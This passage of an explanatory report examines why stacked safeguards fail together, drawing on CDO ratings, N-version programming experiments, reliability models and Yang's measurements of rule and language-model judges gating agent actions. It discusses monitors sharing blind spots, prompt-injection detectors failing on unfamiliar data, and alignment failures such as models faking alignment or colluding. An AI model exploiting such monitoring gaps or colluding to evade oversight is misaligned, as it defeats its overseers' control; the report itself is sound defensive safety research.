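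Prices don't reflect only that probability, because they also include whatever else investors want to be paid for. An interviewee of MacKenzie and Spears said the model might justify a return of 0.03% a year on the most senior tranche, but nobody would go through the legal and administrative work for less than about 0.1%. The skew was therefore good evidence that the model didn't describe the market, but weaker evidence about how often companies would default together.

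Another difficulty was that two different correlations can imply the same risk for a mezzanine tranche. In the ten-loan pool, the chance that the mezzanine tranche loses money rises from 8.6% to 10.2% as correlation increases, but it has to fall to 5% if the loans always default together. When traders tried to work out the correlation for a real mezzanine tranche, they often got two answers and sometimes none.

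In May 2005, Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk. Some hedge funds rushed to exit trades that would lose money if investors became more worried about individual companies than about the whole economy. The skew steepened so much that on some days no correlation reproduced the market prices. This happened far more often in 2007 and 2008, as the cost of insuring the most senior tranches rose above anything the model could produce. Modellers had assumed that lenders always recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes. They got the model working again, most of the time, by letting that share fall when the economy is bad.

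### CDOs made from other CDOs

Banks also pooled the mezzanine tranches of many CDOs and divided that pool into new tranches, creating a "CDO-squared". Coval and colleagues simulated a CDO-squared to find out how much small errors would matter. They used 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a defaulting bond paid half its value. They set the model's correlation parameter to 0.20 for bonds in the same CDO and assumed that bonds in different CDOs defaulted independently.

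In each CDO, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the mezzanine tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. The CDO-squared pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided them at the same points. The table shows the rating, without plus or minus signs, that each tranche would deserve if one assumption were wrong.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
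|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | B | C | BBB | below the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Doubling the default probability from 5% to 10% reduced the ordinary senior tranche's expected payoff by only 0.01%, although its rating fell. The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared lost half its expected payoff from the same error, and a quarter when the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.60. A default probability of 7.5% would hardly have changed the bonds' rating, but it was enough to lower the mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB.

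The simulation understates the risk of the CDO-squared, because a recession would affect all 40 pools at once. Coval and colleagues explain that pooling averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers and leaves mostly the risk they share. If two ten-loan pools from the middle row of the table have the same good and bad years, the correlation between any two loans' defaults is 0.08, but the correlation between losses on the two mezzanine tranches is about 0.45. Multiplying the tranches' separate loss probabilities gives a 1% chance that both lose money, but the actual chance is 5%. An analyst who used the correlation between loans as the correlation between tranches would greatly underestimate how often both tranches lose money.

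### How the top ratings performed

The worst losses came from CDOs that held tranches (slices) of securities backed by large pools of mortgages. These asset-backed security (ABS) CDOs were in effect CDOs-squared.

Based on Fitch's historical figures, an AAA corporate bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. The agencies rated CDOs on the same scale, so investors had reason to expect a similar risk. Coval and colleagues report that in 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the ABS CDO tranches it had originally rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches of ABS CDOs that the bank Merrill Lynch arranged that year, 27 were later downgraded to junk. On Fitch's scale, even the best junk rating corresponds to a ten-year default probability of about 10%, more than fifty times the AAA figure.

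A downgrade is a new forecast rather than a default, so these numbers don't give a realised default rate to compare with the 0.19%. However, MacKenzie and Spears cite actual losses on ABS CDOs of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at the Swiss bank UBS. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) notes that in October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses on these investments at $290 billion, the largest category of loss it counted from the crisis.

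CDOs based on company debt did much better. The derivatives desks that traded them were the heaviest users of Li's kind of model. They had very large losses, but not enough to bring down a major bank. Gaussian copula models were used for both kinds of CDO, so the choice of copula can't by itself explain why one kind did so much more damage.

### What caused the underestimate?

The best-known explanation is that Li's copula formula was to blame. *The formula that killed Wall Street*, a Wired article by Felix Salmon, presents it as the tool that let traders sell vast quantities of new securities. MacKenzie and Spears disagree, noting that the rating agencies had only partly adopted Li's version by the time of the crisis and mostly used simpler one-period models like CreditMetrics.

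They also found that modellers knew the Gaussian copula had weaknesses. Of the five who gave an opinion of it in interviews before the crisis, four were critical. Some had helped to develop it. Modellers kept using it because everyone else did. Accountants let a bank record the expected profit from a ten-year deal on the first day, which raised that year's bonuses, only if a credible model supported the figure, and they accepted the standard model. A trader with a better one would have had to hedge in ways that looked wrong to the bank's risk controllers, and might have lost money for years before being proved right.

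For the ABS CDOs, MacKenzie and Spears place more weight on how the rating agencies organised their work. One group rated the mortgage-backed securities, and another used those ratings to rate the CDO much as if it held company debt. MacKenzie argues that this let banks profit by turning mediocre mortgage securities into AAA tranches. The banks' demand also displaced the investors who had bought the riskier mortgage tranches and carefully examined the underlying loans.

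Others put more weight on the mortgages' default rates. Coval and colleagues describe how lending standards fell as subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. More borrowers defaulted than the rating agencies had expected, and lenders recovered less from those who did. Coval and colleagues think the agencies probably underestimated correlation too, because many pools held mortgages from the same regions and years.

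The table separates the two errors in the ten-loan pool by listing the chance that the senior tranche loses money under each combination of assumptions. The true default rate is 5% and the true correlation is 0.08.

| Assumed default rate | Assumed correlation 0 | Assumed correlation 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.015% | 0.75% |
| 5% | 0.10% | 1.8% |

The wrong default rate alone makes the estimate about 2.4 times too low, the wrong correlation alone makes it 18 times too low, and both together make it about 120 times too low. Correlation matters more in this example, but the default rate could matter more with other numbers.

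For the real mortgages, the errors in the default rate and the correlation are hard to separate because they had a common source. When house prices fell across the United States, all borrowers became more likely to default at once. Records from periods without such a fall therefore understated both. The organisational explanation is compatible with this, since it concerns why so few people corrected the numbers and why banks relied on them so heavily.

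### What carries over to safeguards

A set of harmful requests that weren't written to defeat the safeguards is like a financial record of only good years. The miss rates and correlation that a developer measures on it may both be too low for the requests that matter most, and adding more requests of the same kind won't fix this. A problem like the CDO-squared's may also arise when a developer combines several probes into one safeguard and several classifiers into another. Combining them removes some of the errors particular to each probe or classifier, so the two safeguards' remaining errors may be more correlated than those of any single probe and classifier.

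Unlike an attacker, a homeowner who stops paying isn't looking for weaknesses in a rating model, but the people who assembled the pools sometimes were. Two of them told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. High yields usually indicate high risk, so these programs were in effect searching for risks that the agencies' models missed. An attacker who tries many versions of a prompt against a stack of safeguards is searching for gaps more directly.

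Traders could also see the correlation skew in market prices years before the crisis, because investors were buying and selling tranches that would lose money only if many companies defaulted. Nobody trades the joint failures of a filter and a probe, so developers have no prices to show them that the assumed correlation is too low. But they can run the same harmful inputs through every safeguard as often as the budget allows and count the joint misses, whereas no bank could rerun a housing crash to see which mortgages would default together.

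## Why do separately built systems fail on the same inputs?

Loans default together because borrowers depend on the same economy. Programs written by teams that never meet have no such obvious link, so in the late 1970s computer scientists proposed combining them to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer.

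### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Airbus was already using two such programs to control the wing slats and flaps on its A310.

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. All 27 followed one specification for the part of an anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. They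 counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases.

The programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

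The counts also show that the average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives 0.36 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 36. Some pairs were much worse. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to share less than one, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

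Redundancy still helped a great deal. For the average pair, the second program was right on about 98% of the inputs that the first got wrong. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that majority votes among three of the programs were on average at least ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

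Some programs failed on the same inputs because the students who wrote them had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, some students calculated the angle between them, and more than one forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. But programs with the same mistake didn't always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers, but this made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

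Different mistakes could also cause failures on the same input. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say that many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. A developer therefore can't rule out joint failures by checking that two safeguards have different weaknesses in their code.

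### The criticism and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that UCLA's own experiments had given different results.

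Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments hadn't tested independence. One had compared the faults in its programs, which doesn't show how often the programs fail together. They added that their own programs failed far less often than those in the only UCLA study with comparable published figures, though they conceded that its test inputs may have been harder. Their best answer was that other researchers had confirmed their result. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

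Another objection was that a joint failure matters only if the programs give similar wrong answers, since otherwise the computer can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't produce a result when one is needed has also failed. The objection is partly valid for machines that can stop safely, but it doesn't apply to a stack of safeguards, because two safeguards that miss a harmful request have both given the same wrong answer by letting it through.

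The experiment was limited to one problem and to programs of only a few hundred lines, written by students. Professionals might make fewer mistakes in common, although one participant with more than ten years' experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still be useful, but they objected to assuming that versions fail independently when calculating its reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

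### How varying difficulty causes joint failures

Separately built programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) expressed this as a formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their argument about programs applies equally well to safeguards.

Let d(x) be the difficulty of case x, the probability that it defeats a randomly chosen safeguard of a given kind. The expected miss rate of a single safeguard is the average difficulty over all cases, E[d].

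Now suppose that two teams build safeguards separately. For a particular case x, one team's result has no influence on the other's, so the chance that both safeguards miss x is d(x) × d(x), or d(x)². Averaging over all cases gives a joint miss rate of E[d²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

joint miss rate = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

The first term is the joint failure rate you get by multiplying the individual failure rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every case is equally difficult. The one-factor model of safeguard scores has the same structure, but Eckhardt and Lee's result doesn't require a normal distribution or any other particular shape.

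Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy and a safeguard misses them 1% of the time, while 10% are hard and it misses them 50% of the time. Then:

- The single miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%.
- Multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.059² = 0.35%.
- The actual joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.51%.

The difference, 2.16 percentage points, is the variance of the difficulty. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of seven, because the cases that reach the second safeguard are not typical. Hard cases are 10% of all cases but 85% of those that the first safeguard misses. The second safeguard therefore misses about 43% of the cases that reach it, although it misses only 5.9% of cases overall.

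Further safeguards of the same kind help much less than multiplication suggests.

| Number of safeguards | Predicted by multiplication | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.51% |
| 3 | 0.021% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0.00007% | 0.31% |

After the second safeguard, almost all the remaining cases are hard, so each additional one only halves the joint miss rate.

A high miss rate doesn't by itself cause this problem. If every case had a 50% chance of defeating a safeguard, joint misses would be common, but multiplication would predict them correctly. The problem can also occur when miss rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee imagined programs that fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and calculated how many a majority vote would need to be wrong on fewer than one input in a billion. It would need five if the programs failed independently, but 17 if inputs varied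 in difficulty as they had assumed. They chose those difficulties for illustration because nobody had measured any.

The formula describes the average over all the pairs of safeguards that teams might build. A particular pair can do better or worse, and might share no misses. A developer can't calculate d(x), the share of possible safeguards that would miss x, from only one or two safeguards. The theory explains why multiplying the individual miss rates usually underestimates the joint miss rate, but the developer still has to measure the joint rate for the pair in use.

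Improving safeguards can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, by Popov and Littlewood, examines how debugging may make each program more reliable while reducing the differences between them. If developers fixed both safeguards in the example above so that they never missed an easy case, each safeguard's miss rate would fall from 5.9% to 5%, but the joint miss rate would only fall from 2.51% to 2.50%. The second safeguard would then miss half of what the first one missed.

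### Why different methods can help

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption by giving each development method its own difficulty function. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, the chance that both safeguards miss case x is d_A(x) × d_B(x). Averaging over cases gives

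joint miss rate = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B)

A covariance now replaces the variance. It is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and zero if there is no tendency either way. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, the joint miss rate can be lower than the product of the two methods' individual miss rates.

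The table assumes 10,000 harmful requests and the same miss rates as before, 1% for easy requests and 50% for hard ones. Each safeguard finds 1,000 of the requests hard and misses 590 in total. The rows differ only in how many requests are hard for both safeguards.

| Requests hard for both | Requests both miss | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 251 | positive |
| 500 | 131 | positive |
| 100 | 35 | zero |
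| 0 | 11 | negative |

In theory, safeguards that work in different ways, such as a text classifier and a probe, should fail together less often, but the benefit depends on different inputs being hard for each.

The joint miss rate of a mixed pair, with one safeguard from each method, can't exceed the average of the rates for two A safeguards and two B safeguards, because (d_A − d_B)² is never negative. If those two rates are equal, mixing methods can't increase the joint miss rate. But if one method is much better, using it twice may be best. Suppose method A has a 1% chance of missing any given case and method B has a 20% chance. Two A safeguards would both miss 0.01% of cases, while both safeguards in a mixed pair would miss 0.2%.

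There is little evidence about how often the covariance is negative in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. It was negative in another experiment, where researchers had deliberately put errors into programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call this case rather contrived. They think the difficulties of real methods are probably positively correlated, and that nobody could currently justify assuming otherwise. They also show that the same equation holds for two finished programs, each of which either fails or succeeds on a given input. The covariance is then the phi term in the formula for the joint miss rate.

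### Common causes and the beta factor

Input difficulty may explain only part of the correlation between safeguards' failures. In Yang's tests, it accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation between language-model judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. Several safeguards can also fail at once because of a single condition, called a common cause. For instance, if two classifiers run on the same server, an outage might disable both, however easy the input is.

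Engineers in the nuclear and process industries often represent common causes with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group and that all other failures are independent. If two components each fail with a small probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

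joint failure probability = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* applies the model to two disks, either of which can keep a computer's storage running. Each disk has about a 1.7% chance of failing within a year, and β is 8%. The common cause contributes 0.08 × 0.017, or about 0.0014, and independent failures contribute (0.92 × 0.017)², or about 0.0002. The total chance that both disks fail within a year is about 0.0016, around five times the 0.0003 that ReliaSoft gets by ignoring the common cause.

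A third disk would reduce the independent term to almost nothing but leave the common-cause term unchanged, so the joint failure probability would fall only from 0.0016 to 0.0014. Multiplying the three disks' individual failure probabilities would give 0.000005. The joint failure probability can't fall below βp, however many disks the engineer adds. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, leaves out the independent term.

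According to the trade site Instrumentation Tools, many industrial plants use a beta factor (β) of 1% to 5% when they follow good engineering practice, but the right value can be much higher when they don't. The blog post *Typical Common Cause* cites US nuclear guidelines with a starting estimate for engineers who have no data of their own. The estimate gives a 70% chance that β is below 5.2% and a 95% chance that it is below 18.1%, so β could be well above the usual range. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) uses operating experience to provide separate beta factors and checklists for different types of equipment.

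Developers shouldn't use these values for AI safeguards. Fitting the model to the two judges in Yang's tests that shared about half their misses requires a beta factor of about 46%.

The beta-factor model may also misrepresent the effect of adding safeguards. In the example with easy and hard cases, a beta factor of about 40% reproduces the joint miss rate for two safeguards. With that same factor, the model predicts that 2.4% of cases will get past all three safeguards, but the actual figure is 1.25%. In the example, a third safeguard may still catch a hard case that the first two missed, whereas in the model a common cause that disables the first two always disables the third.

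### Shared errors in language models

Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with doing so. Different models might make different mistakes, which would also be a reason to use several as safeguards.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers would have agreed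 13% and 33% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which features of a pair are associated with higher agreement. The table gives the estimated increase in agreement for each feature, in percentage points, with the other features in the regression held constant.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not included |
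| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduces how often their wrong answers agree. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The effect of accuracy is worrying because developers want accurate safeguards. As models improve, they may stop making their own unusual mistakes but keep making the ones that most models make. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that testing a program may catch unusual faults more easily than common ones. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. If the official answer is wrong, two accurate models may both choose the right one and be marked as making the same mistake.

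These percentages from Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong (the joint miss rate). Two models could fail independently and still choose the same wrong answer every time both fail. Safeguards that can only allow or block always agree in this way when they miss the same request, because both have allowed it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring a joint rate. They had 20 language models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Multiplying the individual rejection rates can therefore greatly underestimate how often models all reject the same person. These shared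 rejections weren't necessarily shared mistakes, since many of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

Shared errors also affect models that check other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A monitor might likewise approve an AI agent's action because it shares the misunderstanding that led the agent to propose that action.

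### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

The seven alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compare try to make the model itself safe instead of filtering what goes in and out:

- Human feedback and AI feedback train a model on ratings of its answers, given by people or by another AI.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
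- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that a model uses to represent concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai assess whether each of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of each technique failing. They ran no experiments, and base their answers on how each technique works and on published research. For example, they judge that human feedback is safe from collusion between AIs, because people supply the ratings. The table lists the techniques they consider vulnerable.

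| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
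| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

They marked three of the 49 combinations as unclear: debate's cost, and how Scientist AI would cope with extreme capabilities and with collusion.

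AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. All three fit easily into how companies already train models, so a developer who combines them for convenience may gain little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether developers can combine these two.

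Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some of the scores are debatable. For instance, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as safe from both. Choosing different conditions could also change the amount of overlap found.

Even if every score is right, counting shared weaknesses doesn't give a probability of joint failure. Littlewood and Miller's formula for that probability uses the probability of each condition and the chance that each technique fails under it. If the conditions don't overlap, each one adds the product of these three numbers to the joint failure rate. A condition with a 10% probability that defeats each technique half the time adds 2.5 percentage points. One with a 0.1% probability that defeats each technique a tenth of the time adds 0.001 points. Dung and Mai's table would mark both techniques as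 vulnerable in either case.

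## How often do AI safeguards miss the same case when nobody is adapting to them?

In a study from October 2026, Yang counted how often gates on an AI agent's actions miss the same dangerous actions. For example, a command that deletes a folder of downloaded code packages is harmless, but nearly the same command can erase everything on the computer. Both examples come from *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes the software that includes Yang's rules.

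Yang tested five gates on 1,119 labelled actions from three collections. One gate is a set of 174 rules that each search an action's text for a pattern. The other four are language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each gate can allow an action, let it run with a warning, block it, or ask a human to review it.

| Collection | Actions | Actions to block | Missed by the rules |
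|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, used to tune the rules | 300 | 129 | 8 |
| Independent, written later but then used to patch the rules | 630 | 344 | 21 |
| External, on areas the rules don't target | 189 | 87 | 46 |
| All | 1,119 | 560 | 75 |

Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave away the threat. When Yang showed the descriptions to an extra judge, made by DeepSeek, its misses on the external collection fell from five to zero.

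Nobody rewrote the actions to get past these gates, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed had measured their seven safeguards under attack.

### Two judges compared with rules and a judge

Multiplying the miss rates predicts the number of shared misses well for the rules and Opus, but not for Opus and Haiku. The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%), and the two judges, Opus and Haiku, each missed 59 (10.5%). The rules and Opus shared seven misses, close to the predicted eight, but Opus and Haiku shared 29, far more than the predicted six.

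Opus caught 68 of the 75 dangerous actions that the rules missed. Haiku caught only 30 of the 59 that Opus missed, even though Haiku caught 89% of dangerous actions overall.

Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs made up of a judge and the rules.

These counts use what Yang calls the primary definition, which treats a request for human review as a catch. The strict definition treats it as a miss, because the gate hasn't stopped the action itself. The choice of definition changes some results considerably.

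### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

Yang summarises each stack as a number of independent layers. Suppose a stack had n independent layers that each missed a share g of cases. Its joint miss rate would be gⁿ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Real layers have different miss rates, so Yang sets g to their geometric mean, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Two layers then count as exactly two if their joint miss rate equals p₁p₂.

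For Opus and Haiku, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so the measure is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3 layers. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so the measure is −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1 layers. This is slightly above two because the rules and Opus shared slightly fewer misses than multiplying their miss rates predicts.

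The lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, occurs when the best layer catches everything that any other layer catches. The joint miss rate then equals the best layer's miss rate, so

floor = ln(smallest single miss rate) / ln(g)

Opus and Haiku have equal miss rates, so their floor is 1, and their 1.3 layers are about a third of the way from complete overlap to independence. The floor is higher when miss rates differ. GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of cases under the primary definition, and pairing it with the rules gives a g of 4.4% and a floor of 1.36. This floor is above 1 because, even with complete overlap, the pair would miss only 1.4% of cases, fewer than a single layer that misses 4.4%. A value of 1.4 would therefore mean almost complete overlap for this pair, but a modest benefit from combining Opus and Haiku.

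The table gives results under the strict definition.

| Stack | Actions missed by every layer | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Opus and Haiku | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
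| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

If the four judges were independent, they would all miss about 0.03% of the 560 actions, or less than one. They all missed 19, or 3.4%. The rules caught 17 of those 19, so the value of 2.77 for all five layers is imprecise because it rests on only two joint misses.

The measure describes how independent the layers are, but gives little information about how good they are. Two independent layers that each miss half of the harmful cases count as two layers, even though a quarter of those cases get past both.

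The miss rates of individual safeguards also changed much more between model versions than the overlap did. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions in the main test. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 when Yang repeated the test, but it raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. Under the strict definition, pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules paired with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

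To make such comparisons, Yang had to record which version gave each answer. In the main test, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches, although Yang had requested the newer one. In 36 of those 50, only the recorded version showed the change.

### Which layers added protection?

Using judges from different vendors helped little. Under the strict definition, pairs of Anthropic judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with an Anthropic judge were worth 1.34 to 1.44. This small advantage may not be real, because Yang had no record of which GPT-5.5 version and settings produced the answers. Yang did have these records for DeepSeek's judge, and its pairs with each of the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

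Yang measured how much a new layer adds to three judges. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the actions that all three missed and the new layer caught, then added up the four counts, so the same action could count up to four times. Under the strict definition, the total was 86 for the rules and 22 for a fourth judge, although their average miss rates were almost the same. Under the primary definition, the totals were closer, at 31 and 21.

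Better rules didn't necessarily make the stack safer. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud computing, which lowered the rules' strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the larger set of rules caught the same 86 joint misses as before, and on the external collection, all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught. A developer who looked only at the rules' miss rate would have thought the stack had become safer. This is only one pack, so other additions could do better.

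A much weaker set of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, but it caught nine of the joint misses under the strict definition. A layer's own miss rate was therefore a poor guide to its value, whether that rate was high or low.

Rules can work well alongside a judge in the areas they were written to cover. Yang's follow-up report, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), tested a judge that could override the rules only when it was confident. On the independent collection, this design reduced the miss rate from 6.1% to 0.9% without raising the false alarm rate of 2.1%.

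They help much less on the external collection, where they missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. Even if their misses were independent of a judge's, they would let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

Unfamiliar inputs can affect trained classifiers even more. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. At a 1% false alarm rate, one detector caught 95.1% of injections on a benchmark that had supplied some of its training data, but 2.1% on another.

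### Did the rules fail independently of the judges?

There are too few joint misses to tell easily whether the rules and a judge fail independently. Yang set a test in advance, using the odds ratio, which is 1 for independent safeguards. The rules would count as independent of a judge only if the data ruled out odds ratios both below 0.5 and above 2. For the rules and Opus, an odds ratio of 2 would mean about 13 shared misses, compared with eight if they were independent.

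None of the four pairs passed. The rules and GPT-5.5 had only two joint misses under the primary definition, and the 90% interval for their odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02. The narrowest interval, for the rules and Sonnet, ran from 0.36 to 1.35 and so still extended below 0.5. Yang therefore concludes that the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but did not establish that they are independent.

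Yang had also planned a looser test, which required phi to be between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was about 8.5. Yang rejected the test because it couldn't distinguish independent gates from clearly correlated ones.

The rules' misses and the judges' misses may be mildly correlated. The rules did worst on the external collection, where Yang's figures imply that no judge missed more than four of the 87 dangerous actions. Combining the collections therefore makes the rules and judges look complementary, which can hide a tendency to miss the same cases within each collection. If we multiply the miss rates of the rules and Opus within each collection separately, we would expect about four shared misses, but they shared seven.

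Yang calculated odds ratios that adjust for these differences between collections. For the rules paired with a judge, the four adjusted ratios range from 1.7 to 4.0, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 for the combined data. None is statistically significant, but all are above 1. The adjusted ratios for pairs of judges are still much higher, ranging from 7 to 43.

The rules also looked less independent on another team's data. Yang ran them and the three Anthropic judges on 558 risky scripts from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. Under the strict definition, every gate missed most of the scripts, with the rules missing 431 and the judges missing 336 to 407 each. To compare these results with the main study, Yang rescaled the number of equivalent layers so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence.

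| Pair | Main study | RedCode-Exec |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Two judges | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The rules still complemented a judge better than another judge did, so developers have good reason to combine rules with judges. But multiplying the miss rates would have been clearly wrong whether a judge was paired with rules or with another judge.

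### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty?

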